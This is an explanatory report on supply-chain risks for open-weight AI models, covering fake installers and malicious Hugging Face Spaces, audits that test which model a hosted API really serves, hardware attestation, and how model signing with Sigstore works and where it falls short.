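Most people who want to try an open-weight model have to install an app before they can choose a model, so a fake installer reaches them before any check on a model file could help. The attacker doesn't need to hide anything in the weights or the chat template, because the user is already running the attacker's program.

### A working app with malware beside it

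In 2025 the security company Kaspersky investigated an attack on people looking for the DeepSeek-R1 model, which it described on its research site, Securelist. The attackers placed a Google ad that was the top result for "deepseek r1". The ad led to an imitation of DeepSeek's homepage, where Windows users saw a single button, "Try now". After a fake test to prove they were human, visitors downloaded an installer.

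The installer offered Ollama and LM Studio. It downloaded and ran the genuine installer for whichever app the user picked, while installing malware in the background. The user got the app they wanted, so they had little reason to suspect anything. Checking the app or the model afterwards would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers had altered neither.

The malware, which Kaspersky named BrowserVenom, changes browser settings so that all web traffic passes through a server the attackers control. Encryption would normally stop that server from reading the traffic, because a browser refuses a connection unless an authority the computer trusts has vouched for the website. BrowserVenom adds the attackers' certificate to the computer's trusted list, which lets them decrypt the traffic and collect sensitive data. Someone who had chosen a local model for privacy would have exposed nearly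 everything they did in a browser.

Kaspersky detected infections in Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, India, Nepal, South Africa and Egypt, but gave no total. The list probably depends partly on where people use Kaspersky's products. Russian comments in the fake websites' code suggest that the developers speak Russian.

BrowserVenom quits if the user doesn't have administrator rights, so an ordinary Windows account would have stopped that part of the attack. The installer also tried to download another program. Kaspersky could not obtain that program but suspects it was a further way into the computer.

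### Installers for products that didn't exist

Fake apps do well when people expect a product the real developer doesn't offer. Kaspersky's *Trojans masquerading as DeepSeek and Grok clients* describes a post linking to a fake DeepSeek program for Windows that had 1.2 million views. Some commenters warned that the link was malicious, but none pointed out that DeepSeek had no Windows program at the time. The views may have come from paid promotion, and they don't show how many people installed the program.

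Some fake installers contain no malware. In *Look Before You Leap*, a report for the security company McAfee, Tyagi and Mohanasundaram (2025) found some "DeepSeek" installers that stole passwords, recorded typing or mined cryptocurrency. Others only installed other software, such as the audio editor Audacity, to earn their distributors a commission. Several unrelated Android apps used DeepSeek's icon to attract downloads. These tricks are dishonest but do much less harm than a password stealer, and a count of "fake DeepSeek apps" could include both.

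DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on April 24, 2026, but did not publish an official V4 repository on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Within hours, someone created a fake one. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that the attacker set up the account, the page and the download in about 45 minutes, using DeepSeek's logo and its real test scores. Microsoft observed the first victim's download about four hours later. The download installed a program that steals passwords and other data.

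The fake then ranked high in search results. When Microsoft searched Bing four days later for the model's weights on GitHub, the malicious page came first, above DeepSeek's official page on Hugging Face. On Google, the page and two copies of it were three of the top four results. A search on GitHub for a V4 installer returned only the fake.

The page looked suspicious on closer inspection. It contained no working model code, a single author had made all nine changes in one burst, and it listed two different licences. But someone who went straight to the download button would have missed these signs. The attacker also replaced the download at least twice in three days without changing its name, so a scan of one version was weak evidence about the next. GitHub removed the page after Microsoft reported it.

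VPNCentral's *Fake DeepSeek TUI GitHub Repositories Push Rust Malware at Developers* describes a similar attack in 2026. DeepSeek TUI is a genuine coding agent that people control by typing commands. An account named Hmbown publishes it, not DeepSeek, so visitors could not identify the genuine program by looking for DeepSeek's account. The fake weakened Windows' built-in antivirus, installed more malware and set itself to run whenever the computer started.

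The two GitHub attacks may be connected. Both used malware that also appeared under the names of other AI products, and researchers have linked both to fakes of OpenClaw, another AI tool. VPNCentral doesn't name the researchers behind its account, which makes the details harder to check. It also doesn't say how many victims there were.

DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part V* describes attackers who offer Chinese users fake installers for DeepSeek and Doubao, another Chinese chatbot. The attackers store the files on GitHub and on cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Alibaba, so a download from a well-known site is not necessarily safe.

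### How often each route appears

The best available comparison comes from Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, a review of the security company's cases from July 2, 2025 to June 29, 2026. Analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but only 34 were genuine attacks with an AI element. Sophos added four that its analysts had found separately, for a total of 38.

Thirty of the 38 cases involved fake AI software. In two others, someone tampered with a software package used by AI developers, and in three the attackers used AI as a tool. Typically, a victim searched for an AI coding tool and reached a fake site through an advertisement or a manipulated search result. Many of these sites had polished installation instructions that told the visitor to copy and run a command. Sophos doesn't say how many victims arrived each way.

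These numbers are better evidence of attackers' methods than of the risk to people who use open-weight models. Attackers used the name of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in 26 of the cases. The victims were customers who pay Sophos to monitor their computers, so most home users would not appear in the review.

Sophos describes no case that began with a tampered model file, though security software is much more likely to detect a password stealer than a hidden instruction in a chat template.

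### Apps hosted on Hugging Face

People can also use a model without installing anything, through Hugging Face's more than 930,000 Spaces. These apps open in a browser but run on Hugging Face's servers, so malicious code in a Space's model would normally run on the server, not the visitor's computer. However, a Space can also be an ordinary web page with no AI, and attackers use such pages to send people to malware elsewhere.

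On December 1, 2026, JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces that advertised cheats and similar tools for computer games. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), the Spaces were linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. The GitHub accounts were weeks old and had given each other about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. The Spaces belonged to 175 older Hugging Face accounts, some of which the attackers had apparently hijacked, so an older account did not guarantee safety either.

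JFrog traced one of the fakes, a supposed tool for the game Roblox, to an installer containing a program designed to steal browser passwords, cookies and game logins. The theft began only if a visitor ran the installer or pasted a command into Windows. The 3,501 figure is the number of advertisements, and nobody has established how many people became victims. Both platforms were investigating when JFrog published its findings.

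The final download page displayed a hash and a "clean" result from 72 antivirus products. The hash matched the download, but the attackers had posted the hash themselves. There was no scan report to back up the antivirus result.

Attackers had misused Spaces before. Unit 42 described altered game cheats that downloaded further malware from a Space. In November 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 Spaces with fake login pages for Microsoft, PayPal and other brands. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* that the attackers made 29 of them with DeepSite, an AI website builder on Hugging Face.

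Spaces that do run a model can also be unsafe, often because the developer made a mistake. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) covers 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate, another site that hosts AI apps. Most of its numbers come from automatic analysis, so the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Problem | Flagged automatically | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
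| User input could make the app run harmful code | 1,442 places in apps' code | 83 of 300 checked |
| App wrote its developer's passwords or keys to a log | 936 apps | 94 of 500 checked |

If the samples are representative, about 400 of the input flaws and 176 of the leaks are real. The researchers also checked 100 high-risk apps that the analysis had not flagged and found three input flaws and two leaks.

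Deliberate attacks were rarer. Gu and colleagues found malicious code, such as a hidden way for an outsider to run commands, in 27 apps, or about one in 36,000. One belonged to facebook-llama, the account that Protect AI had reported in 2024 for imitating Meta. Another had been online for more than a year, and a second account had copied it along with its hidden code. The platforms had removed eight of the 27 by the time the researchers finished their paper. A separate search found 43 apps that mined cryptocurrency.

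Visitors may be more affected by what apps record about them. The study found 9,372 apps that logged users' input, including 5,755 that recorded what people typed to a language model. Labels on the input boxes suggest that 62 apps recorded medical information and 138 recorded passwords or access keys. Outsiders could read the logs of public apps on Hugging Face. The company fixed several of the problems that Gu and colleagues reported and paid them $2,369, but the logs were still exposed when they wrote the paper.

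They also found that if a visitor allowed one Space to use the camera, other Spaces could get the same access without a new request from the browser.

### Fakes in the app stores

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, but imitations of popular chatbots still get through. In 2023, Sophos' *FleeceGPT mobile apps target AI curious to rake in cash* described a Google Play app named "Chat GBT", with a logo like OpenAI's. The app locked after three uses and asked for payment. It was gone from Google's store by the time Sophos published the report.

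9to5Mac later found a similar app, an imitation of ChatGPT, at number one in the Mac App Store's Business category, along with a nearly identical app from the same developer. heise online's *App Store* reports that Apple removed a ChatGPT clone with "OpenAI" and "GPT-5" in its subtitle, but only after media coverage.

Some of the fakes did more than charge for a poor chatbot. VPNCentral's *Phishing campaign uses fake ChatGPT and Gemini iPhone apps* describes emails that sent people to apps in Apple's own store. The apps showed a Facebook login screen instead of an AI tool, apparently to collect passwords. Apple's rules ban apps that impersonate others, but reviewers can enforce them only if they notice the imitation.

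These apps imitated closed chatbots and did not claim to run a model on the phone. A complaint on Apple's support forum, *fake deepseek ai app scam*, is closer to the open-weight case, though even a genuine DeepSeek app sends messages to a server. The writer paid for a premium subscription to an app presented as DeepSeek, but the app still showed their free messages as used up. Apple later removed the app. This is one customer's unconfirmed account.

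Four Sophos customers installed a fake extension for the AI search engine Perplexity from Google's Chrome Web Store. The extension redirected their searches and sent out data about their browsing. Its listing showed 10,000 users and 4.7 stars from 67 reviews.

Store reviewers do enforce some rules about AI. In the Apple forum thread *iOS App Review*, a developer complained that Apple had rejected an app under its rules on collecting and using personal data because the app sent data to Google's Gemini. Reviewers may find it easier to spot a missing privacy notice than to work out whether a developer has the right to use a brand.

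### What gets checked before an app runs

Phones and computers use several kinds of check, each of which answers a different question.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Who registered the developer account | Whether that person is honest |
| Code signature | That nobody has changed the app since the holder of a certificate signed it | Whether the app was harmless when they signed it |
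| Malware scan | That the app looks or behaves like known malware | That a new kind of app is safe |
| Reputation warning | That few people have run the file, or that it has a bad record | Whether an unfamiliar file is harmful |

The checks an app goes through depend on the device and on where the app comes from. iPhone users get most of their apps from Apple's store, where every app is signed and reviewed. Android phones scan apps even if they come from outside Google's store. A Mac normally warns against opening a downloaded app unless a registered developer has signed it and Apple has scanned it for malware. Windows scans downloaded programs and warns about unfamiliar ones, but on a home computer the user can often continue anyway.

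A signature is useful only if the company issuing the certificate knows who is receiving it. In March 2026, people on free film websites saw an offer for an "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", which contained a password stealer. The installer had a valid signature because the attackers had fraudulently obtained a Microsoft-issued certificate. One run of the campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices in a single day. Microsoft warns that antivirus products also tend to be slower to detect signed malware at first.

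Microsoft traced that certificate to Fox Tempest, a group that signs malware for other criminals. Microsoft has since revoked more than a thousand of the group's certificates. Revoking a certificate lets Windows reject other programs signed with it, but doesn't protect passwords the malware has already stolen.

| Case | Store review | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserVenom | Never met it | Tried to exempt the user's files from Windows' antivirus |
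| Fake DeepSeek TUI | Never met it | Weakened Windows' antivirus once it was running |
| "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" | Never met it | Had a valid signature until Microsoft revoked the certificate |
| Fake game cheats | Never met it | Displayed an antivirus result with no scan behind it |
| ChatGPT imitations on the Mac | Passed Apple's review | Apple removed a clone after media reports |

The first four reached Windows users through websites, where no store employee checked them. As with models, it is safer to start from the developer's own website than from an advertisement. Apple's store protects against password-stealing programs much better than an open website, but customers still have to check the developer's name.

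### Flaws in genuine apps

The real app can also put its users at risk. In February 2025, DeepSeek's official phone app was the most popular free app on Google Play and third in Apple's store. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the app sent some information about users and their devices without encryption, and that its encryption keys were written into the app itself. Anyone who extracts such a key from one copy may be able to use it against every other user. The reported flaws are not evidence of an attack. The app had passed both stores' reviews and listed the right developer.

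Runtimes have flaws too, such as the one in llama-cpp-python that its maintainers fixed in 2024. A fix protects only people who install the new version.

Hosted apps give some idea of how slowly fixes can spread. Many Spaces use Gradio, a library for building an app's web page. Gu and colleagues found that 139,475 apps, or 14.3 percent of those they studied, used a version of Gradio with at least one of five known flaws from 2023 and 2024 that could let an attacker run code. Of these apps, 113,286 had more than one of the flaws.

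Not all of those apps are necessarily open to attack, because the researchers checked only the version number, and some apps may never use the faulty part of the library. The figure also covers published apps, many of which their developers have probably abandoned, so it doesn't show how quickly people update Ollama or LM Studio at home. But visitors to a Space can't install the update themselves and have to rely on its developer, who may have stopped maintaining it long ago.

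## How can you tell which model an app is really running?

Even a genuine app can run a smaller, older or more heavily compressed model than its label suggests. The label may be imprecise, or the company hosting the model may have set it up badly or be trying to save money. You can inspect a model file on your own computer, but when the model runs on a server, you can see only its answers.

### One name for seven DeepSeek models

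In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with six much smaller models. DeepSeek made the small ones by distillation, in this case by training existing models on text R1 had written. Four were based on Qwen 2.5 and two on Llama 3, as Willison noted at the time.

Ollama listed all seven models in its library as deepseek-r1 followed by a size. DeepSeek's name for one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, shows that it is a distilled model based on Llama, but Ollama shortened this to deepseek-r1:8b. Ollama's *deepseek r1:671b fp16*, a library page from 2025, listed the longer names further down, but it introduced the whole collection as "achieving performance comparable to OpenAI-o1", a comparison DeepSeek had made for the full model.

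People who ran "deepseek-r1" on an ordinary computer were running a distilled model, though they understandably thought it was R1 itself. Even at 4 bits per weight, the full model takes up about 336 gigabytes, which is too large for an ordinary computer to run.

The model behind a name could also change. Later in 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 and released a new 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 3, and Ollama put both under the existing name. Willison pointed out that a request for deepseek-r1:8b, which had fetched a Llama-based model the week before, now fetched a different one.

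By March 2026, Ollama's deepseek-r1 page showed the full name of the model people get if they don't specify a size. It was still the 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 3, and a copy of the page from May showed the same. People who want the full R1 have to add its size. The page is now clear enough for someone who reads it, but an app's menu may show only the short name.

File size is a quick check for local models, since a 5-gigabyte file can't hold 671 billion weights. It won't distinguish two models with 8 billion weights each, but comparing the files' hashes will.

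### Comparing the app's answers with a trusted copy's

Many apps send questions to a server through an API, a connection that lets one program use another company's service. Asking the model what it is provides only weak evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

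A better method is to ask the app and a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times. A model's output is partly random, so even two identical copies will give different answers. The tester therefore uses a two-sample test, which compares how often each answer appears in the two sets and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a simple version with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a tester asks both models 50 times to pick a colour, with these invented results:

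| | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| App | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected in each row if the models are the same | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two rows. The test statistic, chi-squared, adds up the gaps between the observed and expected numbers across all six cells:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

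Red adds 25/25 twice, blue adds nothing, and green adds 25/10 twice, for a total of 7. With three possible answers, the p-value is e^(−7/2), or about 0.03. If the app and the trusted copy had the same distribution, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the provider is honest. A tester who flags every p-value below 0.05 will also flag about five of every 100 honest services.

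The result depends heavily on the number of answers. With only ten answers from each model in the same proportions (6, 3 and 1 against 4, 3 and 3), chi-squared falls to 1.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.5, so the same difference in behaviour is no longer evidence that the models differ.

Asking several questions creates another problem, because one of them may produce a low p-value by luck. Miao and colleagues combine the p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest ones but also allows for the number of questions:

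T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], and combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives 0.03 and four others give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.14, which is too weak to accuse anyone.

Their full test collects 50 answers to each of five questions. They tried it on 16 models, with each one posing as every other. For the four models they studied at different sample sizes, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time with this many answers. Auditing one of those four cost less than five cents, but the tester first needs 5,000 answers from a trusted copy, which cost up to 96 cents.

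### The first audits

The test that started much of this work compares longer passages of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. They then compared the average similarity within each set of answers with the average similarity between the sets:

statistic = similarity within trusted set + similarity within app's set − 2 × similarity between sets

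If those averages were 12, 14 and 11 matching characters, the statistic would be 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To find out whether 4 is surprising, a tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the statistic. If ten of 1,000 random splits give 4 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one model, across nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those Meta's weights gave at both full and 16-bit precision. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all of Perplexity's. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

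A test can fail because a company swapped the model, but also because it compressed the weights, added a hidden watermark to the text or handled a setting incorrectly. Some of the differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers. Disclosure matters because a customer may be happy to pay less for a compressed model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, penalises companies whose answers differ without notice, but not those that state the compression in the product's name.

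Cai and colleagues then showed how a dishonest company could evade such tests. When a simulated provider used a compressed version of a large Llama model for only a fifth of its answers, Gao's test flagged it about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test usually missed compression even when every answer came from the compressed version. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from originals.

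### How Moonshot checks its hosts

Developers of open-weight models have a reason to test hosts themselves, because customers may blame the model when a host serves it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a comparison of the companies that host them. The comparison focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or use another program.

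The check sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot has already put through its own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test with 2,000 conversations, reports two main results. One is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The other measures how well the host's decisions to call a tool agree with Moonshot's:

agreement = 2 × calls made by both ÷ (Moonshot's calls + host's calls)

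If Moonshot's service made 1,000 tool calls, the host made 900, and 800 were in the same places, the agreement would be 1,600/1,900, or 84 percent. Perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. The November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* list agreement of "at least 73 percent" for Moonshot's own faster service, although all 1,984 of its tool calls had the correct format.

Bad results can come from honest mistakes. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes running Kimi K2 in vLLM, a popular server runtime, and trying to match the near-perfect results of the model's maker, Moonshot. Tool calling was "broken" with the default setup. A customer of a host with the same setup might easily have suspected the host of running a cheaper model.

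Moonshot now tries to prevent such problems as well as detect them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems, and it works with runtime developers to fix bugs. It also plans a continuously updated public ranking. Because Moonshot competes with the companies it ranks, there is reason for outsiders to repeat the tests, which they can do with the published tools.

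### The 2026 audits

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) is probably the most useful audit for people who use open-weight models. It cost $7.20 and covered 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions such as "Name a smell", four times each, and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. Most models may answer "lavender", but one that answers "petrichor" tends to give that answer again.

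Ninety-two of the 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. The other four had different explanations:

| Sold as | Closest match | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | The host served a different company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2, an older version | The host turned off reasoning |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | A newer Mistral Small in two of three runs | Unresolved; this was the developer's own service |
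| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B once, Grok 4.5 twice | Unresolved |

The evidence in the first case is strong because it includes token counts as well as the model's answers. Models split text into tokens differently, and the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages. Those counts match Gemma's exactly, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The model also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The host insisted that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. By October 20 the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

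One clear substitution among 96 endpoints could still affect many requests. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a host, and four were billed at the Gemma endpoint's token counts.

Resellers of closed models look much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without saying where they get it, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed an identity test. When the researchers ran the test on honest endpoints they had set up themselves, it gave a false alarm 3 percent of the time, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

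Such a test is less reliable at identifying which model an endpoint is running. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would probably do much worse. The endpoints differed from the real GPT-5 in some way, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

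A service can also pass the identity test and give poor answers. All three services appeared to run the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent through them, compared with 84 percent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services limited how long the model could reason.

For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in November. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the developer and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag, so a single test result, good or bad, is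 little evidence of what a reseller will deliver the next month.

### Why these tests are hard to use at home

Harmless settings can make an honest service fail a test of which model it runs. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed settings such as its instructions or the randomness of its answers. Even some small changes caused frequent failures, and DeepSeek's model failed at least 99 percent of the time when they changed the required style or format of answers. A chat app nearly always adds its own instructions, so its answers will probably differ from those of the same model run without them.

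Some hosts also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the token counts that 75 open-weight endpoints reported with the counts the official chat templates should produce. According to Parikh's summary, 44 percent of the endpoints did not match, and some of those had hidden instructions.

Looking for the closest match among known models tolerates more variation than testing whether two sets of answers are the same. In Parikh's tests, adding a short instruction lowered the identification rate by 6 to 16 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 90 percent with enough answers. But this method always picks one of the models it has profiles for, even if the real one isn't among them. It also isn't designed to catch compression, since a compressed Llama is still closest to Llama.

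A provider can also recognise a test and send its questions to the genuine model. Changing the questions and testing from ordinary accounts make this harder but don't rule it out.

Asking an app a few dozen different questions doesn't produce the repeated answers these tests need, and many apps offer no way to collect answers automatically or control the settings. A sudden drop in quality is a good reason to look for a published audit, but it isn't evidence that the app has swapped models.

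### What the hardware could prove

With hardware attestation, users don't have to guess which model is running from its answers. The server runs the model in a protected area of its processor and graphics chip, which the hosting company can't secretly alter. The hardware calculates hashes of the loaded software and weights and signs them with a key built into the chip. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the host has loaded a smaller or compressed version of the model, the hashes don't match.

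Nvidia offers this technology in its Hopper and Blackwell chips for data centres, and Intel and AMD have similar protection for ordinary processors. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100. When handling 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens a second with protection and 971 without it, a loss of less than 3 percent. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, an increase a person would hardly notice.

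Speed is therefore less of an obstacle than getting hosts to buy suitable hardware and offer attestation, and getting somebody to publish the correct hashes. The software that runs the model also has to be open to inspection, because a customer can't learn what secret software does from its hash. A host can prove which model it ran in other ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that records hashes of the model's internal calculations for later checking, but it also needs the host's cooperation.

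Attestation works well for open-weight models because anyone can hash the published weights. The user still has to trust the chipmaker, and the proof has to reach the user's own device. A reseller between the app and the protected server can read the questions and change the answers unless the encrypted connection runs all the way to the server's protected area.

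## What does a signature on a model prove?

Hardware attestation can show that a server loaded a file with a particular hash, but someone still has to say which hash is correct. Developers can do that by signing their models. A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key or account approved exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are safe or that the signer is the company the user has in mind.

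The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, worked with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer to develop the main method for signing models. It released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signatures.

### Signing three files

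Suppose a developer publishes a small model as three files: the weights, the settings and the chat template. Signing and checking them takes five steps.

1. The developer's signing tool calculates a hash of each file.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the developer has.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and the signature, together in one small file, alongside the model.
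5. The user's tool checks the signature, calculates new hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

The private key has a matching public key, which anyone may have. They can use it to check that a signature matches a particular manifest, but not to sign a different one.

A single signature for the whole manifest prevents someone from combining properly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old template. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this could happen if the developer signed each file separately.

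Suppose someone changes one byte of the template after the developer signs the model, perhaps by replacing a full stop with a comma. The hashes here are invented and shortened, since real ones usually have 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Settings | a940… | a940… |
| Chat template | 3f52… | d81b… |

Even a tiny change to a signed file changes its hash, so verification can fail even if the weights are intact. Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted the model's settings file, the verification tool reported a signature mismatch. A failure doesn't show whether the change was malicious, because a damaged download fails too.

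An attacker who can change the template can probably change the manifest as well, and can also make a new signature.

| What the attacker does | Do the files match the manifest? | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Is the signer the one the user expects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the template | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | Yes | No | Yes, by name |
| Then signs the new manifest from their own account | Yes | Yes | No |

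In the last row, the signature is valid and the files match it. An impostor can produce the same result by signing their own files, so the user has to know in advance whose signature to expect. The signing tool can't supply that identity. According to the documentation for Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a version of the same tool, signing works with default settings but verification has "no sensible defaults".

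The user also has to get the expected signer's name from somewhere an impostor doesn't control. For its Granite models, IBM lists the signing email account on its own documentation site.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OpenSSF's format supports several kinds of signature, which differ mainly in what the developer has to protect and how the user recognises the signer.

| Method | What the developer has to protect | What the user needs to know | What can go wrong |
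|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key | A private key, often for years | The developer's public key | A thief who copies the key can sign as the developer |
| Certificate | A private key, often for years | The developer's name, and which certificate issuer to trust | The same theft, or an issuer that gives a certificate to the wrong person |
| Sigstore | An account, such as one with Google or GitHub | The account's name and the company that runs the login | Someone who gets into the account can sign as the developer |

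An ordinary key has no name attached, so the user has to get the right one directly from the developer. A certificate is an issuer's statement that a key belongs to a particular person or company. Its reliability depends on the issuer's checks, as shown by the group that signed malware with fraudulently obtained Microsoft certificates.

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. The developer logs in to an existing account, and the signing tool creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority confirms the login and issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The tool signs the manifest, sends a record of the signature to a public transparency log, and discards the private key, so there is no key to steal later.

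The certificate has expired by the time most people download the model, but this doesn't invalidate the signature. The log entry has a timestamp, so a user can confirm years later that the developer signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

A user can check that a signature is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one top hash remains. In a log with four entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The user's tool combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result matches the published top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof in a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes.

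The idea comes from website security. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites. In response, engineers created public logs of the certificates that such companies issue. Website owners can use the logs to discover bad certificates for their sites, but the logs can't stop a company from issuing them.

Sigstore's log gives model developers the same opportunity. If a rogue employee signed a sabotaged model as Alibaba, the signature would appear in the public log. Sending a special version to one targeted user would also be harder, because its signature would have to be in the log too. But someone at Alibaba would have to check the log to notice either signature. Red Hat tells signers in its documentation to monitor the log for their own names, and an automatic monitor is still in development.

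### The case for signing

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for signing in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. They point out that nothing on a typical hub confirms that a file is the one its developer meant to publish. A dishonest hub employee or an outsider with a stolen login could replace it. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, and some accounts can change hundreds of models.

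Meiklejohn and colleagues don't expect to prevent such attacks, because nobody has managed to stop stolen passwords or misleading names in other kinds of software either. Their aim is to make tampering detectable. They also answer what they regard as the most reasonable opposing view, which is that other problems are more urgent, the tools are changing too fast and any solution would cost too much. Their answer on the tools is to build signing into the hubs, so that it doesn't depend on each software library. On cost, they timed it:

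| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

For the two larger models, nearly all of this time goes on hashing. The tool can work on several pieces of a large file at once:

hash of file = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

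Here H is the hash function, C₁ to Cₙ are pieces of the file, normally 1 gigabyte each, and ‖ joins the results end to end. Signing adds about half a second, roughly a third of the total for the two smaller models, and most of it is spent contacting the log. Checking a signature takes about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing.

The smaller models would take longer to hash on a typical computer, because the test machine had 128 virtual processors and enough memory to hold the files. A laptop that reads 500 megabytes a second from its drive would need about ten seconds to hash a 5-gigabyte build, which is still short compared with most downloads.

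Checking a file's hash can add almost no time if the software calculates the hash while the file downloads. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured this with 140 gigabytes of data. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time, while hashing afterwards added 53 percent because the computer had to read everything again. The extra time is therefore a weak reason for an app not to check.

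The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats a signature as a claim for which an identified party is responsible. The simplest claim is that these are the right files, but a developer can also sign a statement about how it made the model or how the model scored on a test. Users decide which signers to believe and can stop trusting one whose claim turns out to be false.

Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, but only for users who check the signature, know whose signature to expect and refuse unsigned models. The paper also says that signing eliminates this risk "completely", which goes too far.

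Mihai Maruseac of Google co-wrote the first paper, was an editor of the second and leads OpenSSF's signing project, so the two papers are not independent endorsements. Their descriptions of how signing works are easy to check, but their optimism about its benefits deserves more caution.

### Signed does not mean safe

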